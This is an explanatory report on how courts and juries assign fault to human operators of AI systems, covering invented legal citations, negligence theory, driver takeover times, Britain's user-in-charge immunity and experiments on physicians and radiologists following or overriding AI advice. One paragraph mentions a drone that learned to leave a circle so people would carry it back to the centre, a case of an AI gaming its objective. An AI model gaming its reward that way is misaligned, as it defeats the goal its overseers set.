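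Penalties still vary widely between judges. Charlotin lists two federal rulings from 21 May 2026. A California court imposed no sanction on a lawyer over three invented cases, while an Alabama court disqualified a different lawyer for six months over four false quotations.

### Errors that nobody could see

An invented case is easy to recognise once someone looks for it. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) examines errors that users can't detect by checking. Some AI systems copy human abilities, such as a self-driving car's vision system that labels dogs and buses, and anyone watching can tell when it gets one wrong. But systems that assist decisions are often designed to find what people cannot. If such a system tells a doctor that her patient has a rare disease she had not considered, she may be unable to tell whether it is right, and the patient's injury is often the first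 proof of an error.

Selbst, a law professor, argues from this that no one may be at fault under negligence law. A person breaches the duty of care only if more care would have prevented the harm, and no amount of care at the bedside would have revealed this error. Care could have made a difference only earlier, when someone decided to adopt the system. If that decision was reasonable, perhaps because the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, then holding the doctor liable for an undetectable error would mean holding her liable for every error the system makes. The choice is then "strict liability or no liability", and Selbst doubts that courts would choose strict liability. Fewer patients would be harmed overall, but those the system harmed could get no compensation through negligence law.

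Selbst accepts that misdiagnosis is a foreseeable kind of harm, but the doctor cannot foresee which of the system's answers will be wrong. In Hand's terms, she may know the probability of harm (P) fairly well and still have no reasonable precaution to take.

Selbst allows for several exceptions. For example, an operator must still reject an absurd instruction. In one experiment, researchers trained a drone to fly to the centre of a circle, but it learned to leave the circle because people would then carry it back to the centre. It would be reasonable to blame a human pilot who followed an instruction to leave the circle.

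Systems with readable reasoning can also make errors visible. Researchers built a readable model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, probably because those patients sought help early and hospitals treated them urgently. A doctor who could see that rule and still sent an asthmatic patient home might be negligent. But Selbst notes that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to believe it.

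Selbst's argument is strongest when the software reports nothing, because it might be wrong about any patient it clears. A warning picks out a few people who can have another test. If 5% of the patients whom the imaginary software flags have cancer, the expected loss from ignoring a flag is $50,000, far more than the $3,000 test. The radiologist doesn't need to understand the flag to act on it. Selbst writes that doctors lack a principled basis for contradicting such predictions, but doctors who know the error rate can at least judge how seriously to take one. Selbst's argument would therefore be little help to the radiologist who dismissed the box on the left lung, especially as she could see the spot herself.

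The article also assumed that tools have a single purpose and cause only familiar kinds of harm. AI agents now plan and carry out tasks over many steps. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes harms that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee, but would keep the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings for AI used purely as a tool. Developers of agents may say that a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on why the system failed, which would require developers to keep better records of how they built it.

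### Moving the duty to deployers and developers

Htin agrees that a person often cannot check an AI system's output, but wants to keep negligence law and apply it to the organisations that could have acted earlier. The burden of precaution (B) would then be a hospital's cost of arranging the work and training the staff, or a developer's cost of building a system that people can supervise, instead of the burden of a check the operator could not make.

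The change can make a precaution affordable. The radiologist in the earlier example could not have tested the software with one scan in front of her, but the hospital could test it on old scans whose outcomes it knows. Suppose the hospital scans 20,000 patients a year and the test costs $100,000, or $5 a patient. If the test leads to changes that prevent one missed cancer in ten, it saves $50 a patient, and by Hand's formula the hospital is negligent if it doesn't run the test.

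Htin proposes three duties for deployers. They would have to design the work around human abilities, for example by having a judge write down the reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score. They would also have to show operators when a system is working outside the conditions it was trained for, and practise handling its failures with them.

Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could prove that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Htin draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can add an uncertainty display once, but if it doesn't, every customer has to make up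 for the omission.

The third duty, which deployers and developers would share, is to watch systems after release and report serious failures to a central database.

Parts of Htin's proposal already exist in law. A Texas law protects developers who comply with recognised frameworks, and the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers strict liability for defective products, so Htin would extend that presumption to negligence.

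Most of the standards Htin names describe how to manage risk, so a developer could follow them carefully and still sell a system with errors that nobody can detect, which are Selbst's greatest concern. Compliance would count as evidence of reasonable care, so an injured patient might again get no compensation. On-screen explanations help only if the operator can judge them, as the skin-cancer example shows. Selbst would compensate victims regardless of fault, through strict liability or broad insurance, or prevent more of the harm through regulation. Htin objects that strict liability for rare, unforeseeable harms would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development. They disagree partly about what the law is for, because Htin's duties would prevent more accidents, but Selbst is also concerned with the people whom a reasonably safe system still injures.

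### What counts as knowledge

Negligence requires only that a reasonable person would have known of the risk. Contempt of court in England requires that a lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, and the High Court decided against contempt proceedings in *Ayinde*, as the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports. Conscious avoidance falls between the two. Failla found it in *Flycatcher*, where Feldman was aware of a high probability that his method would produce false citations and avoided finding out.

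Training can help show what an operator should have known. Htin would hold a hospital liable if it taught staff to use diagnostic software but never showed them how it fails. Poor training does not always excuse the operator. Forey said nobody had checked her written work during her training, which her chambers disputed. The High Court still treated the duty to verify as hers. The court added that it would ask in future cases whether the heads of chambers and law firms had prepared their people. A radiologist whose hospital installed software without explaining it has a better excuse than Howe, who chose to use his.

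Warnings are most useful as evidence when they tell the operator what to do. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, had warned in January 2024 that they should not rely on chatbots' answers without checking them. That warning was enough for Forey to act on, because a barrister can look up a case. A radiologist can't tell which scan to doubt from a notice that cancer software "may make mistakes". If the notice said that the software often misses tumours beside old scars, she could order another test for patients with such scars.

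Published error rates make P easier to estimate. Magesh and colleagues found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to the UNC Law Library, and the Sixth Circuit cited their study when it warned lawyers about trusted products. The study appeared in 2025, so current tools may do better. Error rates for particular groups are even more useful. If the maker of the imaginary cancer software reported that it wrongly clears one in 200 patients with scarred lungs, the expected loss for each of those patients would be $5,000, and the $3,000 test would become a reasonable precaution. Disclosed error rates can also affect how mock jurors judge a radiologist. Marketing that overstates a system's abilities can lead its users to underestimate the risk.

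An AI error that was unforeseeable at first can become a known one once similar failures have occurred. Staff at Duke University's hospitals gradually learned how to use an AI system for detecting sepsis by working with it, and Selbst suggests that cataloguing mistakes could shape the legal standard of care in a similar way. Under Htin's proposal, a developer could no longer claim not to have known about a failure once a central database had recorded it often enough.

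Operators can learn from past failures only if they hear about them. VentureBeat quotes Selbst as complaining that corporate secrecy means "we know little" of what companies have learned about their products' errors. A hospital, for example, might log every cancer its software missed but never show the log to its radiologists. In a lawsuit, the log would be evidence that the hospital knew of the danger, and the fact that it was withheld would support a radiologist who said she was unaware of it.

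## Whether the operator had the time and means to act

An operator who knows that a system has made a mistake may still be unable to do anything about it. Their ability to act depends on how much time they have after the system hands them control, how closely they are paying attention, whether they still have the skill for the task, and whether they have the authority to stop the system.

Courts have long made allowances for people who had to act in an instant. In *The Bywell Castle* (1879), a steamship turned the wrong way just before a collision on the Thames that killed more than 600 people. The English Court of Appeal did not blame its crew, because the other ship's bad steering had put them in sudden danger. American lawyers call this principle the sudden emergency doctrine. It does not protect people whose own carelessness caused the emergency, so an adjudicator has to look at the operator's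 conduct in the hours before a handoff as well as their reaction to it.

### How long a takeover takes

Most of the evidence comes from cars, where people now share the driving with automation in two main ways. Driver-assistance systems (Level 2) steer and brake while the driver keeps watching the road. Conditional automation (Level 3) lets the driver look away until the car signals that they must take over.

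Takeover time is the interval between that signal and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases collected by earlier researchers, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when absorbed in a demanding task. In most studies, a minority of drivers need far longer than the rest. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

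An expert witness's statement that drivers need about 2.7 seconds to take over is a poor test of carelessness. A driver who needed six seconds may have been slow without being careless, particularly if the car allowed them to look away. Some of the variation comes from abilities that people cannot easily change. In the experiment in *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether someone avoided a collision after a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. English civil law makes no allowance for a driver's poor working memory, just as it made none for the learner's inexperience in *Nettleship*. But a manufacturer knows that its customers vary and can design for the slower ones.

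Researchers still disagree about how much warning a car should give before the driver must take over. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* describes a debate between those who have tested five or six seconds and those who have tested seven or eight. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm, so more time is not always better. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin.

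Some cars give much less warning than any of these figures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two vehicles in situations that their steering systems could not handle. One signalled an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. That is about a fifth of the average takeover time, so a driver who relied on the signal would almost certainly have been too late. Such a driver's fault would depend on whether they should have been watching the road and could have seen the problem themselves.

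A takeover also continues after the driver's first movement. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of the events they analysed, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these events, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

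These figures do not show that the drivers made things worse. People often take over because the car is getting too close to something ahead, and brakes need time to work. If a car crashes one second after a person takes control, the danger probably began while the system was driving, even though the car's data will show a human in control at impact.

The recorded time of the switch to manual control can also mislead an adjudicator. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system disengaged, so an investigator who counted from the switch would conclude that the driver reacted later than they did. Some of the recordings came from volunteers who had installed driving software called openpilot in their cars, and these drivers may be more interested in the technology than most people.

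### What long watching does to attention and skill

Later researchers found that people who supervise machines lose attention over time much as the wartime radar operators did. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the hard parts and little chance to practise them. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions to check the machine could prevent it.

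In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the legal scholar Joseph Avery uses that review to question the NTSB's finding that Uber had done too little about complacency among its test drivers. Avery argues that if training cannot prevent complacency, it makes little sense to treat the problem as one better training would have solved. But an employer can also shorten shifts or put a second person in the car, and Uber had removed the second person.

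An operator can also be awake but unfit to take over. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can come from hours of monotonous watching. Both reduce a driver's ability to work out what is happening on the road. Avery summarises laboratory studies from the 2010s in which drivers needed at least eight seconds, and sometimes as many as 40, to settle back into driving.

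Loss of skill is harder to measure than attention, and the best-known example comes from aviation. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots put the plane into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the crew had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Pilots can hardly keep up a skill their airline gives them no chance to use, so a fair judgement of their flying has to include the airline's decisions about practice.

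### What each kind of role lets a person prevent

Time, attention and skill matter only if the operator's role lets them change what happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies operators' roles using the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory. An oracle machine is an imaginary program that can pause to ask an outside source a question. The paper treats the human operator as that source, and counts a question as real only if different answers could lead to different sets of final results.

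| Role | Real questions | What the person can do | In radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the system finish, or stop it | The software writes the report and the radiologist can only block it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Decide the final result | The radiologist sees a box and a score, then writes the report |
| Involved interaction | Several, often with no fixed limit | Change the work as it goes along | The radiologist tells the software about an old infection and asks it to compare earlier scans |

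An operator whose actions cannot affect the outcome is only monitoring, however many clicks the job requires. For example, if a hospital makes its radiologist tick ten boxes and none of them can affect the report, she is only monitoring.

A monitor, who can only stop the system, can prevent harm only where stopping is safe. Blocking a doubtful scan report delays the patient's result, which may be acceptable, but stopping a car in the fast lane creates a new danger. Monitors are also especially prone to fatigue and automation bias, and may lack the courage or standing to halt a process their employer wants to continue. Chiodo and colleagues put the Uber test car in this category, although its driver could also steer and brake. She had no way to correct the software's misidentification of what was in front of the car.

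Someone who reviews an AI system's answer only at the end can reject it if it is wrong, but sees little of how the system reached it. The outcome depends on that one judgement, so a confusing display or a late notification can be enough to make it fail. If the only alternative to accepting the answer is to produce a better one, the person may also need to be as skilled at the task as the system. Chiodo and colleagues point out that common designs of this type give the person no way to abandon the task. A button that sends a scan to a second reader would help a radiologist who suspects an error but cannot say what the right answer is.

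Working back and forth with a system gives a person the most chances to catch mistakes and add facts the system lacks. For example, a radiologist who mentions a patient's old infection might prevent a false alarm that she could not have explained from the finished report. But long sessions tire people, and many small exchanges can give an impression of control while changing little.

Chiodo and colleagues also find that this role makes it harder to assign responsibility afterwards. If a radiologist and her software exchanged twenty questions and answers, even a complete record may not show which of them led to the missed tumour. Her contribution is obvious if she only approved a finished report. An adjudicator who looks for the clearest human decision may therefore blame the people who had the least influence over the result.

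They suggest that courts could learn from English cases in which several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and the worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months, letting victims recover full compensation from any one of the employers. Both solutions spread the risk among organisations, and neither would obviously be fair to an individual radiologist.

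### Avery's experiments on drivers and judges

If jurors considered how much control a driver had, they would blame the driver less when a handoff came late or in bad conditions. Avery tested this with 30 American citizens eligible for jury service, recruited through a website that pays research participants. Each participant read short descriptions of sixteen accidents in which an AI was driving, told the human to take over, and a crash followed.

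The accidents differed in three respects. The crash came either soon after the handoff or at least ten minutes later. The AI had handed over either because of slight congestion or because heavy rain had blocked its sensors. The driver's recent practice varied depending on whether the trip had been short or long, or whether the car was of a type that handed over often or almost never. After each description, participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

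The average rating was 12.5, and participants put more fault on the driver in all sixteen accidents. Grouping Avery's published ratings by type of accident shows that time and difficulty made some difference.

| Reason for the handoff | Crash soon after | Crash at least ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Slight congestion | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Heavy rain | 20.1 | 8.8 |

Participants made some allowance for rain, but only when the crash came soon after the handoff, as the control condition would suggest. They made almost no allowance for lack of practice. Drivers whose car handed over control less than once a month averaged 11.8, compared with 12.6 for those whose car did so a couple of times on a typical trip.

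Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias" and argues that people blame operators whom the system has set up to fail. That is doubtful for half of the accidents, in which the driver had been at the wheel for ten minutes to an hour. In three of the rain accidents, the driver had a full minute, which is longer than any takeover time in the studies above and probably long enough to slow down or pull over. The best evidence for bias is an accident in which the AI had driven for hours, then handed over in a downpour only "moments" before the crash. Participants still put most of the fault on that driver, with an average rating of 27. Even there, participants were not told what the driver did in those moments.

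Avery then checked whether the wording of the question had shielded the people who made the AI from blame. Two new groups of 30 read the same accidents, but the top of the scale now stood for the AI's developers in one group and the company that created it in the other. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, respectively. In the developers group, the downpour accident averaged 36.4. After a correction for the number of tests, it was the only accident whose rating was not clearly different from equal fault.

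Another 35 people each read about one accident and answered 14 questions. Their ratings were nearly the same whether Avery asked about fault, blame, cause or legal liability. Avery concludes that laypeople merge these ideas, although real differences could easily go undetected in a group this small. Participants also leaned towards the view that the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI's makers, averaging 65.7 on a scale where 50 meant unsure. In American law, a superseding cause can free an earlier wrongdoer from liability, so jurors who thought this way could clear the makers altogether.

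#### A judge with an AI adviser

In the next experiment, Avery told 65 people about a judge who received an AI's recommendations on bail, the money a defendant must put up to stay out of jail before trial. The judge had to review every case but rarely departed from the AI's advice. For a young Black man charged with assault, the AI recommended $40,000, where $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later concluded that the decision might have resulted from racial bias. Another 65 people read the same story with a human expert in place of the AI.

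Participants blamed the judge more when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human expert. On a scale from 0 (all blame on the judge) to 100 (all blame on the adviser), the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, which is close to an even split. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of doing wrong. Participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18, and those rated higher tended to receive more fault. This differs from Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, in which blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, because Avery's participants had no reason to protect it. But the link between moral capacity and fault was weak and does not prove that one caused the other.

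#### Explaining the handoff problem

Avery also tried to remove the bias. Forty people read the AI version of the bail story, and another 40 read it with three extra paragraphs about research on handoffs. The first group averaged 38.3 and the second averaged 49.4, which is almost equal fault.

Besides explaining the research, the extra paragraphs told participants that the system's design "sets the human up for failure" and that the judge had no way to discover whether the AI was right. A defence expert might argue this at a trial, but the other side's expert would dispute it, perhaps by pointing out that the judge could have compared the $40,000 with the usual bail. Opinions also varied more among participants who read the explanation, and Avery suggests that the explanation may have led some of them to blame the judge more. The experiment concerned a judge who had time to think but little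 means of checking the advice, so it does not show that an explanation would help a driver who had only seconds.

All of these experiments were small, and the participants answered alone. Real jurors hear witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Research on whether discussion improves jurors' judgements is inconsistent, but groups often end up with more extreme views than their members started with. Avery warns that if this happened in these cases, juries would judge operators even more harshly than the participants did.

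Avery suggests that judges should explain to jurors how factual cause, proximate cause and moral blame differ. Another suggestion is to have the jury decide what caused the harm before it considers liability, as an American judge did in lawsuits over the drug Bendectin. Nobody has tested either idea on handoffs, and Avery's results give a reason to doubt the second. The 35 people who answered 14 questions believed that the driver caused the accident about as firmly as they believed that the driver was at fault. They answered both questions in one sitting, though, so deciding on cause first might still make a difference.

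### Britain's user-in-charge immunity

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead settles in advance who counts as being in control. A "user-in-charge" is someone in a vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. The government can authorise a feature only if it is satisfied that the feature can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driven, such as when it runs a red light.

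The protection can continue after a handoff. If the car steers into danger, returns control and crashes a moment later, the person is still immune from liability for an offence that resulted from what the car did, unless their own driving after the handoff fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances and so contributed to the offence. A driver in Avery's downpour accident could rely on this rule if the car had caused the danger.

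In return, the user-in-charge has to stay ready. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a December 2025 call for evidence, explains that they must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. They may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they are needed, but they may not use a mobile phone.

The most important limit on the immunity comes from the transition demand, the signal for the person to take over. The car must keep driving safely for a set transition period and signal again when it ends. From then on, the person is responsible for how the car drives, even if they have not touched the wheel. But the car must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond, and if it fails to do so and an offence results, the immunity still applies.

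Users-in-charge are also responsible for where they leave a parked car and for unpaid tolls. They lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The car's data will therefore be important evidence. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that access to that data will be a major issue for insurers too.

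The Act does not set the length of the transition period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Liang and colleagues' review, but less than the slowest drivers need. The Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should set its own minimum and whether the minimum should vary with the situation or the person.

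The immunity would spare some operators the kind of judgement that Avery's participants made, but it is narrow. It covers criminal offences and penalty charges, not civil claims. It also excludes drivers of Level 2 systems, who must watch the road. The Uber test driver could not have claimed it, because her job was to monitor the car and step in.

Nobody can use the immunity yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government has not yet written the detailed rules on authorising vehicles and on transition demands. In June 2026 it consulted on a statement of safety principles, which will define how safely a self-driving car must drive but will not cover the return of control to a person, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*. In October, the technology industry's trade body, techUK, wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety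 standards proposed by the government* (2026) that it expects a consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year.

Other parts of the Act are moving faster. In April 2026 the government presented regulations to Parliament for a permit scheme covering automated passenger services, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that restrictions on marketing driver-assistance systems as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects authorisation of self-driving vehicles to begin in the second half of 2027. Until then, criminal law in Britain treats a person who takes over from a driver-assistance system as having been the driver throughout.

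## Whether the operator followed or overrode the AI

An operator with the time and authority to act still has to decide whether to follow the system. Its output may be right or wrong, and the operator may follow or override it, so there are four possible cases, but adjudicators mostly see two of them.

| | Operator follows the AI | Operator overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Usually no harm and no complaint | Harm, with the right answer already on file |
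| **AI is wrong** | Harm, and the operator can point to the AI's advice | Usually no harm, and nobody notices the good decision |

The hypothetical radiologist overrode a correct output, so the patient's lawyer can show a jury the box that the software drew in the right place. If she also dismissed a hundred false boxes that year, none of those patients had a reason to sue. Adjudicators in lawsuits therefore see an operator's bad overrides and almost none of the good ones. Lawsuits also make the software look unreliable, because when an operator followed it and someone complained, it was usually wrong. The hospital's records would show the cases that led to no complaint, if somebody asked for them.

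### When the advice departs from usual practice

Professional negligence also depends on whether the advice matched the profession's normal practice. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen combined that question with whether the advice was correct and whether the physician followed it, which gives eight scenarios. They reworked the scheme in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), using the example of a physician treating a patient with chronic migraines. The standard drug is Oldrug. Newdrug, a cancer treatment, may work far better against migraine but can have severe side effects. An AI system recommends one of the two, and the physician decides which to prescribe.

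In four of the scenarios, the patient gets the right drug and has nothing to sue over. These are the other four.

| AI's advice | Physician's decision | Likely result under current American law |
|---|---|---|
| Oldrug, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | Not liable |
| Oldrug, which is right | Overrides it and prescribes Newdrug | Liable |
| Newdrug, which is wrong | Follows it | Liable |
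| Newdrug, which is right | Overrides it and prescribes Oldrug | Not liable |

A physician who prescribes the standard treatment is safe from liability whatever the AI recommended, because her liability depends only on which drug she chose. The safest way for her to use AI is therefore to confirm decisions she would have made anyway. If she uses it only that way, her patients lose any benefit its more unusual advice could have brought.

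Price, Gerke and Cohen expect the last two rows to change, but at different speeds. American courts usually protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. Once enough doctors rely on AI recommendations, a doctor who prescribes Newdrug on an AI's advice will have that defence. But the same doctrine protects a doctor who keeps prescribing Oldrug, so overriding the AI would take much longer to count as a fault. Even then, courts would hardly expect doctors to follow an AI blindly. The chapter's example is a system that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide for a pregnant patient with mild nausea.

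### An experiment on accepting and rejecting advice

Juries usually decide American malpractice trials, and jurors may not reason as legal scholars do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using a March 2020 sample of American adults that matched the population by age, race and sex.

Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's approved system, Oncology-AI, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher score means a lower risk of liability. Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers excluded 693 who failed questions about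 the story and 11 for other reasons.

Participants gave the highest average rating, 5.77, to the physician who accepted standard advice and the lowest, 3.87, to the one who rejected it. The physician who accepted the nonstandard advice averaged 5.09, and the one who rejected it and gave the standard dose averaged 4.55. Participants thought it slightly more reasonable to give five times the usual dose on an AI's advice than to keep to the usual dose against that advice. Price and colleagues expected the opposite from the law.

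Tobia and colleagues call the pattern "follow both", because participants gave credit both for standard care and for following the AI. The ratings in each version had a single peak, and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of an importance scale. This suggests that the averages did not come from two separate groups, one that cared only about standard care and one that cared only about the AI.

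The experiment cannot separate the effect of following the AI's advice from the effect of the advice being right or wrong. The patient always came to harm, so the advice was always bad when the physician accepted it and good when the physician rejected it. Participants may have marked down the physician who rejected it for passing over an answer that would have worked, whether or not it came from a machine. The experiment also had no version without an AI, so it cannot show whether having one helps or hurts a physician.

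*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German university hospitals. German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, so in practice physicians there judge other physicians. The table shows the average ratings from both studies.

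| Group | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The preference for the physician who followed unusual advice disappeared, and all three groups gave statistically equivalent ratings for accepting and rejecting such advice. A physician who overrides an AI's standard advice and departs from usual practice still fares worst. The German physicians were the most lenient group and gave the AI's advice more weight than the laypeople did. Court-appointed experts may differ from these physicians, since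 the experts tend to have more specialist and courtroom experience.

### Missed scans and the AI's error rates

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* is closer to the radiology case, and it included a version without AI. Its 1,334 participants read about a patient or family suing a radiologist over a missed abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one story and a cancer in the chest in the other. The first story was read by 652 participants and the second by 682.

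Each group had five versions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In two, the AI also missed the abnormality, and one of these gave the AI's false omission rate of 1%, meaning one in a hundred of the scans it cleared had an abnormality. In the last two, the AI flagged the abnormality, and one of these gave its false discovery rate of 50%, meaning half of its flags were false alarms. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

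| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave her no clear protection, because the drop from 56.3% to 50.0% could easily be chance. When the AI disagreed with her in the brain-bleed case, the figure rose by 16.6 points. If no error rates were shown, the software could therefore hurt her defence considerably without helping it much. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

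Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist in both stories, but more in the brain-bleed case. There, the share of participants siding with the patient fell by 16 percentage points when the AI had also missed the bleed and by 24 when the AI had flagged it. In the cancer case, the share fell by about 7 and 6 points respectively, so a defence lawyer couldn't count on the larger effect. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the illnesses and outcomes as differing in seriousness.

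Bernstein's explanation is that people think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the results for false alarms better than those for missed bleeds. A system that is wrong about only 1% of the scans it clears is very reliable, so participants may instead have concluded that a bleed both it and the radiologist missed was hard to see.

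An older experiment also suggests that a decision aid's reliability matters. Lowe et al. gave actual jurors an invented lawsuit over a failed audit. The jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding a highly reliable aid than for not using one. When the aid was unreliable, the auditor's use of it made almost no difference to their judgments.

### Why the false discovery rate matters

An invented hospital can show what a 50% false discovery rate says about a dismissed flag. Its software reads 10,000 head scans, of which 982 contain a bleed. It flags 1,800 scans, 900 of them correctly, and clears the other 8,200, which include 82 bleeds. These figures give the two error rates in Bernstein's experiment:

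False discovery rate = 900 false flags ÷ 1,800 flags = 50%

False omission rate = 82 missed bleeds ÷ 8,200 cleared scans = 1%

Suppose a careful radiologist looks at every scan the AI flags for a bleed. She correctly dismisses 855 of the 900 false flags (95%) and wrongly dismisses 90 of the 900 real ones (10%). About 9.5% of the 945 flags she dismisses were therefore correct.

Now suppose the hospital buys software that finds the same 900 bleeds with only 100 false flags, a false discovery rate of 10%. The same radiologist, reading just as carefully, dismisses 95 false flags and the same 90 real ones. Almost half of the flags she dismisses are now real bleeds. Dismissing a flag from this program is about five times as risky as dismissing one from the first, so she needs a much better reason.

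The false discovery rate is a defence for a radiologist who looked at the flagged scan, because it explains why she often disagrees with the software. It does not excuse ignoring a flag, since a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed is a strong reason to look again. After a careful reading finds no bleed, a 9.5% chance of one remains, which is still large under the Learned Hand formula. If a missed bleed costs $1 million, the expected loss on each dismissed flag is about $95,000. A colleague who read the dismissed scans and caught one missed bleed in ten would save about $9,500 a scan, far more than a second reading costs. The hospital is better placed than the radiologist to arrange second readings.

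Adjudicators also need to know where the rate came from. If the hospital used the first program in a clinic where only 100 of 10,000 patients had a bleed, the program would find about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 990 other patients. More than nine in ten flags would be false, although the software had not changed. A rate from the maker's own tests may therefore be of little use in judging the disputed flag.

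### How often professionals follow wrong advice

Anyone judging a professional who followed bad advice should consider how often competent colleagues do the same. Estimates of that rate depend heavily on what researchers count.

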